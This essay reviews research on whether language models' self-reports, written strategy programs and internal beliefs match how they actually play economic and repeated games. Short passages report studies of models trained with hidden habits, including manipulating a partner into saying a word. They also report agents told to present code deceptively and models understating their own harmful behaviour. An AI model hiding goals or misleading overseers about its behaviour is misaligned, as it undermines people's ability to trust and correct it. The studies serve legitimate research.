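Economists often use short choice tasks to estimate what people value. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) tested whether such estimates predict play in repeated games. Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B completed 15 sets of one-off choices, such as dividing tokens between themselves and someone else. They also played three games of up to five rounds with a scripted partner whose rule was given in the prompt. From each set of decisions, the researchers estimated how much weight a model gave to the other player's payoff relative to its own.

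All three models weighted the two payoffs about equally in the one-off choices but gave the partner's payoff almost no weight in the games. One game was a public goods game in which a contributed token returned less than one token to the contributor but more than one to the two players together. Leaving aside environmental effects and unequal rates of return, a player who weights both payoffs equally should contribute everything, while one who cares only about its own payoff should contribute nothing in the last round. In that round, Muse and Qwen earned a lot and left their partners with little, although their earlier choices predicted a more even result.

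The models' play was still fairly consistent, since estimates from one game helped to predict choices in the others. A less direct method has also worked in a trust game. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) asked models what they expected of other players, and fed the answers back as new examples until the answers settled. These expectations were better than data from human players at predicting how much the models themselves returned.

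Survey questions may also predict a model's behavior better than choice tasks do. Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, asked 54 models how willing they were to take risks and had them choose between gambles and sure payments. They then measured how risky the models' advice was on dilemmas written by people, such as whether to start a new career. Models that described themselves as more willing to take risks gave riskier advice, but their choices in the gambling task did not predict how risky their advice was. The researchers found a similar pattern in people.

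This is some of the best evidence for asking models about themselves, but it comes from comparing different models. A survey may correctly identify the more cautious of two models without showing when either will take a risk. That limitation matters in repeated games, where a strategy is a rule for how to act in different situations.

### Whether a self-description is about the model

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether models can predict how their behaviour differs between situations. They used nine existing evaluations, none of them a repeated game, and 12 models, counting three frontier models twice, once with reasoning and once without. In one evaluation, the situations were exam subjects, and the researchers measured how often a model gave up a correct answer in each subject when the user disagreed. They then asked each model to predict its own rates.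 The table shows the average correlation between various predictions and a model's measured behaviour, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, shown its own results in other situations | 0.19 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, shown the questions but asked about "capable AI agents in general" | 0.28 |
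| Other models, shown the questions and asked about themselves | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

More information improved the predictions, but asking a model about itself predicted its play no better than asking it about AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the models were describing how AI assistants usually behave, which they could have learned from text about AI. The frontier models' self-descriptions were not detectably more accurate than those of smaller models, although the data can't rule out a modest improvement.

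When predicting from a description, the models also gave themselves rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower than those they gave AI agents in general. If this carries over to games, a model asked how often it breaks agreements will probably give too low a number, and asking it about a typical AI agent would give a less biased answer.

Evidence of self-knowledge is better in narrower tasks. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a model (trained it further on a smaller set of examples) to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. Its predictions were more accurate than those of a second model trained on records of the first model's behaviour. This suggests that the first model had access to information the records did not contain.

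Others dispute how well models know themselves. Models that resemble each other give similar answers, and *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites a study of judgements about language in which this similarity explained most of the advantage that models had in reporting on themselves. Blandfort and Pawar argue that the second model in Binder and colleagues' comparison learned from only a limited set of examples. They also point out that predicting one response is different from predicting a tendency across many situations. When they fine-tuned four models on records of each model's own behaviour, the models learned to predict that kind of behaviour, but the training also changed it, so the new predictions partly described the models as they were before training.

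### Describing a trained habit

In the experiments most favourable to self-description, researchers train a habit into a model and then ask the model about it. Betley and colleagues, in *Tell me about yourself* (2025), trained models to make risky choices without describing the habit to them. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that one of these models, when asked how it chose between lotteries, answered "Risk-seeking".

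*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated three of these experiments. Models trained to take risks described this habit correctly in every answer, and models trained to write insecure code described theirs correctly in 82 to 85 percent of answers. Other models learned to manipulate a conversation partner into saying a particular word, and they revealed this goal in 56 to 72 percent of answers. Some of the questions were easy, though. One asked the model to choose between "risk" and "safety", so a guess would be right half the time.

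*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes a harder test by Plunkett and colleagues, who trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices using random weights for the features of each option. In choosing a flat, for example, a model might give a large weight to ceiling height and a very small one to rent. The models then had to report the weights without seeing any of their own choices. The reported weights had correlations of 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that drove their choices. Untrained models could not guess these weights, so general knowledge about sensible preferences doesn't explain the result. Training on examples of accurate reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75. The models may still have been recalling a fact about themselves learned in training, rather than observing how they decide.

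However, models often fail to report trained habits. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained many copies of a model, each with its own habit, such as adding errors only when asked to fix spelling. They then asked general questions, such as whether the model had any unusual characteristics. Qwen3 models with 0.6, 4 and 14 billion parameters all described their habit less than 10 percent of the time. The researchers next trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on models paired with correct descriptions of their habits. With the adapter attached, models not used to train it described their habit successfully 38 percent of the time at the smallest size and 77 percent at the largest.

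Differences in the questions probably explain much of the gap between these results and Betley's. Asking a model whether it prefers risk or safety reveals which habit is being studied, while asking about unusual characteristics requires the model to identify the habit first.

Adapters can also produce false descriptions. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested the same kind of adapter on seven trained behaviours, including some that appeared only under narrow conditions. It missed some of the seven entirely and consistently reported wrong behaviours instead. Their own version gave some correct signal for all seven and made about half as many false reports.

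### Strong habits and conditional ones

Models may be able to describe strongly trained habits but not weak or context-dependent ones, which would reconcile these findings. Consistent with this, Mahajan and colleagues found that models' stated preferences matched their behavior much better when the models could decline to state a weak preference.

Strength is not enough, though, because the copies in Shenoy and colleagues' experiment rarely described habits that the researchers had trained into them. It may not be necessary either. Before any practice, Plunkett and colleagues' two models were asked to report weights that nobody had trained into them. Their reports correlated with their actual weights at 0.46 and 0.40, only slightly below the figures for trained weights. That comparison is uncertain, because a model can partly guess ordinary preferences from common sense, but not the random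 ones it was trained to have.

Context dependence seems to matter more. Abels and colleagues also told their models what to value, which should produce about as clear a preference as a prompt can. When they told a model to care only about the environment, the environmental weight they inferred from its play was 0.99 in a game about preventing a shared loss and 0.42 in a game about using up a common resource. A description based on that instruction would have been accurate in the first game and badly wrong in the second.

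If this is right, a model that always defects should be able to describe itself about as well as one that always takes risks, because each habit can be described in one word. Tit-for-tat is harder to describe because it requires different moves after different histories, and the responses that Pal and colleagues recorded from Claude depended on two previous rounds. None of the experiments on trained habits used a strategy for a repeated game. A direct test would train separate copies of one model to play always-defect, tit-for-tat and grim trigger, then ask each copy what it would do in the histories where those strategies differ. If accuracy depends on the strength of the habit, more training should make all three descriptions accurate. If strategies are harder to describe when their moves depend on history, the copy that always defects should describe itself correctly long before the other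 two.

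## Strategies written as rules or code

A program has to return a move in every situation that comes up, so it is much easier to test than a model's description of its own strategy, which can leave gaps. But the model might still make different moves than the program does if it chose them one at a time.

### The same decision, coded and made directly

In *PyGAAMAS*, a project at the French computer science laboratory LIRIS, models wrote a Python program to make the decision in the dictator and ultimatum games, and also made the decision directly, 30 times each at a temperature of 0.7. In the ultimatum game, the direct decision was whether to accept 40 dollars out of 100.

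| Model | Offers its program accepts | Median direct response to 40 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 20 dollars or more | Accept |
| Llama 3.3 | 30 dollars or more | Accept |
| Llama 3 | 50 dollars or more | Accept |
| Qwen3 | 50 dollars or more | Accept |
| Mistral-Small | 50 dollars or more, and some from 25 to 49 at random | Reject |

Llama 3 and Qwen3 wrote programs that reject any offer below half, but contradicted them by accepting 40 dollars in most of their direct decisions. GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.3 acted consistently with their programs' thresholds of 20 and 30 dollars, but this is a weak test because their decisions would have fit any threshold up to 40 dollars. Mistral-Small's program can accept or reject 40 dollars, so neither response would contradict it.

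The results for DeepSeek-R1 are unclear. LIRIS reports that the model's program also rejects offers below half, which would agree with the model's median rejection of 40 dollars. But the project's summary concludes that DeepSeek-R1 does not generate valid strategies, and several other results list no working code for it. A smaller version of the model produced code with perfect scores in one game and no valid code in another.

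In the dictator game, GPT-4.5's program kept about 70 dollars out of 100, while the model kept a median of 50 when choosing directly. Llama 3.3's program split the money equally, but the model kept a median of 60 dollars when choosing directly. Writing code therefore didn't make the models consistently more or less generous.

The mismatches may arise because a direct decision concerns one offer, while a program needs a threshold that covers every offer, and half is an obvious choice. Chance may also contribute. LIRIS's success rates for code are always 0, 0.5 or 1, which suggests that it tested very few programs per model, perhaps only one. A second program from Llama 3 might have had a different threshold.

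Both games consisted of a single decision, so accepting or rejecting an offer could not affect later offers. In a repeated game, a model might accept 40 dollars early on and insist on half later, and a program for that game would have to cover both cases.

LIRIS included one task with several rounds, in which models predicted an opponent's next move in rock-paper-scissors. GPT-4.5 wrote a program that predicted whichever move the opponent had played most often. This works against an opponent that always plays the same move, but not against one that cycles through two or three. When the models made their predictions directly, four did clearly better than chance against the unchanging opponent. GPT-4.5 was not one of them, so its written rule was better than its own play against that opponent.

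### Following instructions in code and in direct choices

LIRIS also told models which preference to act on. They chose between four ways of dividing 1,000 dollars, all of which lost some of the money. The dictator and the other player could get 500 and 100 dollars, 100 and 500, 400 and 300, or 325 each. The correct choice depended on whether the models were told to maximise the dictator's income, the other player's income, the total, or the smaller of the two incomes. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

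| Model | Method | Own income | Other's income | Total | Smaller income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Code | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4.5 | Direct | 100 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Llama 3 | Code | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3 | Direct | 100 | 90 | 40 | 73 |
| Mistral-Small | Code | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mistral-Small | Direct | 40 | 94 | 76 | 16 |
| Qwen3 | Code | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
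| Qwen3 | Direct | 0 | 80 | 93 | 36 |

The code that the first three models wrote followed the instruction every time, but their direct choices often didn't. Some of the errors were arithmetic, such as treating 500 + 100 as more than 400 + 300. A program avoids this kind of error because the computer does the sum. Part of the gap between code and choice therefore comes from calculation errors, and the model may have been trying to do the same thing both times.

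Qwen3's results show that writing a strategy as code isn't always better than choosing each move directly. Qwen3 maximised the other player's income in 80 percent of its direct choices, but its program failed completely at this. In another game, one option paid more whatever the other player did. Qwen3's program never chose that option, while Qwen3 chose it directly in 50 to 100 percent of trials, depending on how much help the prompt included.

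### Writing a strategy and then playing it

Sreedhar and Chilton (2024) found much closer agreement in *Simulating Strategic Reasoning*, which used a five-round ultimatum game with one dollar to divide in each round. A single prompt asked GPT-4 to create strategies for a proposer and a receiver, each either fair or greedy, and then to simulate the game. They report that a player caused an error by not following its strategy in only 1 of 40 simulations.

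Their breakdown of errors is less favourable, with gameplay mistakes in 5 of the 40 simulations. They checked moves against both the strategies and human behaviour, so the moves in some of those five may have followed the strategy and differed only from how people play. If all five departed from the strategy, the rate would be 12.5 percent. GPT-3.5 made gameplay mistakes in 9 of 40.

This was an easy test of whether a model follows its own rules. GPT-4 had instructions in its prompt to make both players follow their strategies, which appeared a few lines above the moves in the same output. It also wrote both players' moves, so it controlled which situations came up. In one printed game between two fair players, the proposer offers 50 cents in all five rounds and the receiver always accepts, so the receiver's rule of rejecting anything lower never applies.

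The proposer's strategy was also incomplete in 19 of the 40 simulations, with no instructions for some situation that could arise. One greedy proposer was to start at 10 cents and raise its offer by 5 cents after each rejection. It had no rule for what to do after an acceptance, so any offer it made then was consistent with its strategy.

Sreedhar and Chilton also ran the game with a separate agent for each player, which is harder because neither agent controls the other's moves. None of the 40 runs with GPT-4 or the 40 with GPT-3.5 had gameplay mistakes. However, each agent saved its strategy in memory, and the printed logs include a comment applying the strategy before each move. One fair proposer planned to offer 50 cents and drop to 40 after "several" acceptances. It offered 50 cents three times and then 40 cents twice. The plan was loose enough that dropping the offer a round earlier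 or later would also have fit it.

The larger mismatch in this experiment was between the assigned personality and the written strategy. In 16 of the 40 single-prompt simulations, GPT-4 wrote a receiver strategy that did not fit the personality it had been given. One strategy for a greedy receiver accepted any offer above 40 cents, which is less than an equal split. With separate GPT-4 agents, the receiver's strategy did not fit its personality in 5 of 40 simulations.

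### From an attitude to a program

To study many strategies at once, researchers usually have a program make all the moves. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for prisoner's dilemma strategies with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude. The models wrote them in words, ChatGPT-4o turned them all into Python, and the programs played matches of 1,000 rounds. A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, used newer models and games with more players.

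The meaning of an instruction can change at each of these steps. When a model turns an attitude into words, two different attitudes can produce the same strategy. Without errors in play, the neutral and cooperative programs from ChatGPT-4o cooperated with each other in 99 to 100 percent of rounds, so asking for neutrality produced cooperation. When Willis and colleagues had ChatGPT-4o criticise and rewrite its aggressive strategies, the revisions also made them more cooperative, although the requested attitude was the same.

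The setting also mattered. Some prompts described a real-world situation with the same incentives as the prisoner's dilemma. Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy for academic scientists deciding whether to share their findings, but it stopped refusing when the prompt described commercial engineers instead.

Even near-synonyms can lead to different strategies. In the follow-up, the researchers asked for group-minded strategies, describing them as "altruistic", "benevolent", "collective" or "prosocial". In a game about harvesting a shared resource, the "collective" programs behaved more like the selfish programs than like the other group-minded ones. This was true of all three models tested: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini.

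A strategy can also change when its description is turned into code. In the 2025 experiment, ChatGPT-4o coded Claude's strategies as well as its own, and the researchers fixed bugs by hand when the intention was clear. A "Claude" program could therefore be the work of two models and a person. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, each model coded its own strategies, and the researchers kept programs with mistaken strategic logic as long as they ran. Those programs were entirely the model's own work, but they may not match their descriptions.

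One of Gemini's selfish programs plays a public goods game in which each of four players either contributes a point or keeps it, and the contributions are doubled and shared equally. A comment at the top of the program describes the strategy as inspired by win-stay, lose-shift. After contributing, the program does follow that rule: it contributes again if it earned at least 1 point and stops if it earned less.

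The strategy departs from win-stay when it keeps its point and all three other players contribute. It has then earned 2.5 points, the highest possible payoff, so under win-stay it would keep its point again, but it contributes with a probability of 75 percent unless it is the last round. The comment also mentions "probabilistic reciprocation", so the description isn't false, but a researcher who relied on the strategy's name would usually predict the wrong move here.

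### What the programs show about the models

Writing a strategy as a program lets researchers test it in every possible situation. In a four-player game of seven rounds, zero to three of the other players can cooperate in each round, so the number of possible histories before a move is 1 + 4 + 4² + … + 4⁶ = 5,461. The follow-up ran each of its 9,216 programs on all of them, about 50 million combinations, and repeated each combination 30 times in case the program used random numbers.

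This approach shows differences that are not visible in the instructions. In the public goods game, the group-minded programs cooperated in 68 percent of situations when Claude wrote them, 67 percent when GPT did and 39 percent when Gemini did. The selfish programs cooperated in 8 to 14 percent.

Willis and colleagues confirmed that programs labeled aggressive defected more on average, but they note that they can't guarantee this for every program. Programs labeled cooperative may also cooperate less when moves are subject to error. Claude's cooperative programs earned nearly 3 points a round when they played one another without errors. When each move had a 10 percent chance of being flipped, they earned about 2 points under two of the three prompts, which the researchers take to mean that about half of the rounds ended in mutual defection. The flipped moves created defections that the programs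 then punished.

All these results describe the programs, so they can't show how the models themselves would play from round to round. The researchers chose this design partly because earlier work had found that models choosing one move at a time miss simple patterns, such as an opponent copying their moves. They therefore had reason to expect the code to play better than the model.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the programs models write play differently from the models themselves. The cooperative and neutral programs mostly cooperated in the first round and then played something close to tit-for-tat. When Pal and colleagues asked GPT-4o for single moves, its answers fitted grim trigger. The prompts were different, so this isn't a controlled comparison. A better test would give the same histories to a program and to the model that wrote it, under the same instructions, and count how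 often their moves agree.

### When a program or an interpreter makes the move

In an open-source game, the players submit programs that can read one another's code, and the programs then make all the moves. This turns a written policy into a commitment, because the player can't act differently once the game starts. The classic example, dating to work by Moshe Tennenholtz in 2004, is a program that cooperates only if the other program's code is identical to its own. Two copies cooperate even in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma and get 3 points each. If one player submits a program that always defects instead, the code no longer matches, so both programs defect and get 1 point each.

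To use such commitments, a model has to understand the code it reads. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models 239 prisoner's dilemma programs and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88 percent of the time when the researchers hid the names of the strategies, and 84 percent when they replaced every name in the code with random text. Models were less accurate on programs that used random numbers. Since the opponent never defects, the test can't show whether a model can tell tit-for-tat from grim trigger.

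In a second experiment, the model Kimi K2 wrote a program for each of ten consecutive games, seeing its opponent's code and results after each game before writing the next program. Each program was binding for only ten rounds. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, classified only 9.9 percent of the later programs as unconnected to the opponent's previous one. The way Kimi K2 revised its programs was therefore also a strategy, but one that could not be read from the code of any single game. To predict the whole series, a researcher would need to know both the code and how the model revised it.

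A program's code determines its moves, but its comments and variable names may not match what the code does. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents to use deception where it helped, including in how they presented their code. Only these agents often wrote programs that GPT-4o judged were mainly meant to mislead.

In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) replaced the program with a document in ordinary language. The dictator either splits a sum equally or takes all of it, and each pair of strategies plays twice, with each strategy as dictator once. Claude Opus 4.6 reads both players' documents and decides what the dictator's strategy requires. For example, one strategy always takes the whole sum, while another splits it with recipients that show "reciprocal cooperation norms".

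Unlike a program, an interpreter can handle a phrase like that, but it has to decide what the phrase covers. In a tournament of nine strategies, GPT-5.6 Sol made the same decision as Claude Opus 4.6 in 79 of 81 cases. Claude Fable 5 did so in 78, although another Claude model filled in for eight decisions that Fable 5's safety filters blocked. The disagreements were all about borderline classifications, such as whether a strategy counted as reciprocal. This is strong evidence that the documents were clear to other models, but it isn't evidence that a document's author would make the same choices when playing directly.

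Some documents leave the decision entirely to the interpreter. One strategy, Mirror, shares if and only if the recipient would share with it. When Mirror meets a copy of itself, the rule allows both to share or both to take. Claude Opus 4.6, the interpreter, chose to share. Glass attributes this outcome to the interpreter rather than the strategy.

A player can lose a lot when its document is misread. In Glass, a dictator divides 60 units, and receiving an amount v is worth ln(1 + v). A dictator that shares gives up ln 61 − ln 31, or about 0.68, while the recipient gains ln 31, or about 3.43. A player wrongly classified as a defector once therefore loses about as much as it would by sharing unnecessarily five times.

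### Strategies that involve chance

A strategy such as "forgive one defection in ten" requires a player to act at random with a chosen probability. Language models can easily state such a probability but may not be able to follow it when they play. Silva (2024) tested this in *Large Language Models Playing Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium Games* with matching pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails. One player wins a point from the other if the choices match and loses a point if they differ. An opponent can exploit any predictable pattern, so in equilibrium each player chooses at random, with equal probability for heads and tails.

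Mistral v0.3 stated this equilibrium correctly, but when asked to play, it chose heads in 77.9 percent of 1,000 runs. When the prompt also told it to play the equilibrium strategy, the figure rose to 81.6 percent. An opponent that knew this could win an average of about 0.63 points a round (0.816 − 0.184) in a game that should be even.

The model did no better at rock-paper-scissors. It correctly stated that each move should have a probability of one third, but it never chose paper in 1,000 runs. When instructed to play the equilibrium, it chose scissors 74.6 percent of the time. A second small model gave similar results. Larger and more recent models may do better.

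The mismatch occurs because a stated probability and the probability of a move come from different parts of the process. The model produces "50 percent" as text, but the chance that it plays heads depends on the probability it assigns to that word when it answers, and on the temperature setting. Suppose it assigns 60 percent to heads and 40 percent to tails at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the sampling procedure squares both numbers and rescales them, so the chance of heads becomes 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 69 percent. At zero, the model always plays heads. In all three cases, the model could say that its strategy is to play heads 50 percent of the time.

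Code can randomize a model's choices by drawing a random number, but the model still has to work out the right probabilities. When Silva asked Mistral to choose in Python, it wrote a program that picks heads or tails with equal probability. In a modified game, the model's opponent gained 7 points instead of 1 if both chose heads. The model should then have played heads only one fifth of the time, which gives the opponent the same expected score for either choice (7 × 0.2 − 0.8 = 0.6 for heads and 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for tails). Its program still chose heads half the time.

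Newer models often write code with randomised policies. One altruistic program by Claude Haiku 4.5 always cooperates if at least half of the other players did so in the previous round. Below that level, it cooperates with a probability of 70, 40 or 25 percent, depending on how many cooperated. A researcher can read these probabilities from the code, but would have to estimate them from many moves if the model were playing the game itself.

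Small probabilities take the most rounds to check. Suppose a model states that it forgives 10 percent of defections but retaliates every time. If each decision is independent, the chance of n retaliations in a row under the stated strategy is 0.9ⁿ. This first falls below 5 percent at n = 29, so a researcher who uses that threshold needs 29 rounds that each follow a defection. For a stated forgiveness rate of 1 percent, the researcher needs 299.

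Most games are too short to test whether a player forgives at the rate it states. In a ten-round game, at most nine rounds can follow a defection, and a player that forgives 10 percent of the time has a 39 percent chance of retaliating in all nine. Asking for the same move repeatedly is more practical. In Pal and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 retaliated fifty times in a row, which a player that forgives 10 percent of defections would do only about 0.5 percent of the time.

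## From reasoning to the chosen move

Unless a program makes the moves, a model has to choose each one from the record of play in its prompt. It can go wrong at any of four steps. Suppose the other player has been alternating between options J and F, and both players score only when they choose the same option.

| Step | Correct result | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Read the history | The other player chose J, F, J, F | The model loses track of a round |
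| Estimate the next move | The other player will choose J | The model predicts F because F came last |
| Draw a conclusion | Choosing J earns the most | The model predicts J but decides on F |
| Output a move | J | The model decides on J but outputs F |

A belief-action gap can arise only after the model makes its estimate, when it draws a conclusion or outputs a move. The estimate usually covers only the next move, so making it is a smaller task than forecasting a whole game.

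A model that answers with a single letter may never go through these steps separately. To study them, researchers ask for the estimate in words, extract it from the model's internal activity, or have the model write out its reasoning.

### GPT-4 in the Battle of the Sexes

One of the earliest examples comes from the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two players want to do the same activity but each prefers a different one. In Akata and colleagues' version, if both players choose football, one gets 10 points and the other gets 7. The scores are reversed if both choose ballet, and neither player gets any points if they choose differently. People who play this game repeatedly often take turns getting their preferred activity.

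GPT-4 played ten rounds with a program that alternated between two options, starting with the one GPT-4 preferred. GPT-4 chose its preferred option every time, so the two players matched in five rounds and GPT-4 earned 50 points. If it had alternated too, it would have earned 85.

The researchers then tested whether GPT-4 could recognise the pattern by asking it to predict the program's next move. Its predictions were correct from round five, or from round three when they described the game as one between two other players. GPT-4 could therefore predict the alternation, but its own moves did not reflect it.

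However, the predictions came from separate runs. In the original games, GPT-4 had to answer with one token, so it may never have formed a prediction before choosing. The results show that it could work out the pattern when asked, but not that it had an accurate belief during play and ignored it.

GPT-4 played differently when it was asked for a prediction before each move. It began to alternate, matched the program in eight rounds and earned 71 points. The published article dates the change to round five, while the 2023 preprint by Akata and colleagues dates it to round six. Both may describe the same moves, since the program chose GPT-4's preferred option in round five anyway.

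The improvement was not reliable, though. When the program was the first player, GPT-4 matched its choice in only three of ten rounds after making predictions, compared with five without them. In a larger test with 195 people, those who played against the version of GPT-4 that predicted first coordinated with it more often in the Battle of the Sexes and scored about 0.7 points more per round.

Not every uncooperative move reveals a gap of this kind. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 refused to forgive a single defection by a player who then cooperated. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 in advance that this player would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in all ten rounds. That earns the most points against such a player, so GPT-4 was acting on what it had been told rather than failing to notice the other player's cooperation.

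### Predictions that a model overlooks or changes

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Serve as Rational Players in Game Theory?*, asked models to predict the opponent's move and choose their own in the same conversation. In their one-round game, one of the opponent's two options always gives the opponent a higher payoff, so the model should predict that option and choose its best reply. They tested four versions of the model's payoffs, with 20 trials of each. The table shows how many of the 80 trials each model got right.

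| Measure | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Best move, with no request for a prediction | 22 | 2 |
| Correct prediction | 77 | 79 |
| Best move after making a prediction | 37 | 55 |
| Best move when the prompt gave the opponent's choice | 70 | 80 |

GPT-4 almost always predicted the opponent correctly, but then chose the wrong move in about a third of the trials. It made no errors when the researchers gave it the same information. It could therefore work out the best reply to a known move, but did not always use its own prediction to do so.

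Fan and colleagues identified two kinds of error. Sometimes a model overlooked its prediction of the opponent's move and compared its options as if the opponent might choose either one. GPT-3.5 often did this. It chose correctly in about 60 percent of trials when its two options had the same average payoff, but in only about 30 percent when the wrong option had the higher average. GPT-4 more often replaced a correct prediction with an incorrect one when choosing its move.

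A model can also describe the history correctly but then form an estimate of its opponent that contradicts the description. In rock-paper-scissors, GPT-3.5 correctly described an opponent that cycled through the three moves, then wrote that the opponent followed no specific pattern. A move based on that estimate would have been consistent with it, despite the earlier error.

### Correct calculations that a model does not follow

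A similar mismatch can occur without an opponent. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested Gemma 2 27B on a bandit task, in which a player repeatedly chooses among buttons with unknown average rewards. They asked the model to write down a standard algorithm for the task, calculate a score for each button and press the one that scored highest. The algorithm adds a bonus to the scores of rarely tried buttons, since they may be better than they look.

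The model's calculations identified the right button 87 percent of the time. The researchers report that even then, the model pressed that button in only 21 percent of cases. In 58 percent, it made a "greedy" choice, pressing the highest-scoring button among those it had already tried. These percentages may be shares of all decisions rather than of those with correct calculations, which would fit the 87 percent total. If so, the model followed 21 of every 87 correct calculations, or about 24 percent.

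Under the researchers' definitions, a greedy choice differs from the best one only while some button is untried. So the model's main error was sticking with buttons it knew when, by its own calculation, an untried one was better. When the researchers arranged for every button to be tried once at the start, Gemma 2 27B performed almost as well as the algorithm.

This is strong evidence that a model can write out a correct procedure and then not follow it, but it concerns a 2024 model and one specific failure, a reluctance to explore. In a repeated game, the same reluctance might keep a model from testing whether an opponent would cooperate again.

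### Finding an estimate inside the model

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu looked for estimates in the models' internal activity. They studied Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in repeated games with two options, a simplified poker game, and The Chameleon, a word game in which one player tries to hide that they don't know the secret word.

As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called hidden states. The researchers recorded a hidden state just before the model chose its move, then trained a linear probe to predict a fact about the game from it. A probe of this kind computes

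b = softmax(Wh + c)

where h is the hidden state, W and c are numbers learned in training, and softmax turns the results into probabilities. In a repeated game, b might be a 70 percent chance that the opponent plays A and a 30 percent chance that it plays B.

For the repeated games, the researchers trained the probes on 65 percent of 4,000 separate histories, used 15 percent to choose the training settings, and tested the probes on the remaining 20 percent. They trained the probes to predict the opponent's true strategy rather than the model's answers. The researchers use the term "internal belief" only for information that a probe can recover, whether or not the model uses it.

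They compared these internal beliefs with the model's verbal answers by giving it the same game and asking about the hidden fact. The probes were more accurate than the verbal answers in four of five tasks, including estimating the opponent's strategy and identifying a hidden poker card. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, where the researchers had to use a cruder method than a trained probe. A model can therefore have more information available when it chooses a move than it reports when asked.

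But a probe might partly compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the model. To check this, the researchers trained a similar linear formula on the raw facts of the game. It did almost as well as the probe at estimating the opponent's strategy, a task close to counting how often the opponent has played each option. It did no better than chance at identifying the game's equilibrium or which of two described types the opponent was, while the probe did much better on both. The evidence that the model computes these facts is therefore stronger for the equilibrium and the opponent's type than for the opponent's strategy.

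### Weak points in reading the history

Llama may also lose information about the middle of the game. In round 15, the opponent's moves from that part of the game were the hardest to recover from Llama's hidden states, and the first and most recent moves were the easiest. This matters more if a model's stated strategy is grim trigger, which depends on whether the opponent has ever defected, than if it is tit-for-tat, which depends only on the opponent's last move.

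Models also responded less to new evidence as games went on. In one example, the prompt described an opponent that plays A either 28 or 63 percent of the time, depending on its type. By Bayes' rule, each A should multiply the odds of the 63 percent type by 0.63/0.28, or 2.25. If the two types were equally likely at first, one A should raise the probability of the 63 percent type to 69 percent.

The researchers compared the changes in the models' internal beliefs with the changes that Bayes' rule requires. By round ten, the correlation between the two had fallen to less than half its initial value. Llama's early changes were about the right size, but its later ones were too small. A model could therefore react slowly to a newly hostile opponent because its estimate is poor, even if it acts on that estimate perfectly.

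### What acting on the estimate would earn

To measure the belief-action gap, the researchers calculated the best response to each internal belief. This is the move with the highest expected payoff when the opponent's possible moves are weighted by their probabilities under that belief.

Suppose option A earns 6 points if the opponent plays A and 2 if the opponent plays B, while option B earns 3 and 5, respectively. If the opponent has a 70 percent chance of playing A, the expected payoff is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8 points for option A and 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 5 = 3.6 for option B. A model that chooses A with 60 percent probability averages 0.6 × 4.8 + 0.4 × 3.6 = 4.32 points, or 0.48 less than it would get by always choosing A.

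In about 95 percent of 1,000 games with random payoffs, always choosing the best response to the model's internal belief would have earned more than the model's own play. But this figure includes very small gains. In the example above, a model that chose A 99 percent of the time would lose only 0.012 points, and the game would still count toward the 95 percent.

Llama's own play covered 34.4 percent of the distance between random and perfect play. Acting on its internal beliefs would have captured 96.2 percent of the remaining improvement, bringing it about 97 percent of the way. The researchers got the same overall result when they considered only each model's most probable move, and when they used verbal reports instead of probes, so the gap doesn't depend on how one interprets the hidden states.

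This gap may not always come from a failure to use a belief. In half of all two-option games with random payoffs, one option is better whatever the opponent does. The paper's example prompt is such a game, with option B earning 9.6 or 7.9 points and option A earning 4.2 or 4.4. A model that chooses A there has failed to compare the payoffs, and a better prediction of the opponent's move would not help.

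The opponents also never reacted to the model, although the prompt said that players might adapt. Giving up points to encourage later cooperation would therefore have counted as a mistake. This probably explains little of the gap, because only about one in 144 random games is a prisoner's dilemma.

In another test, the researchers altered a model's hidden states to shift its internal belief about which strategy the opponent was using. In repeated games, this moved the model's play in the expected direction in about 70 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent by chance. The information that the probes found therefore influences the model's moves, but not strongly.

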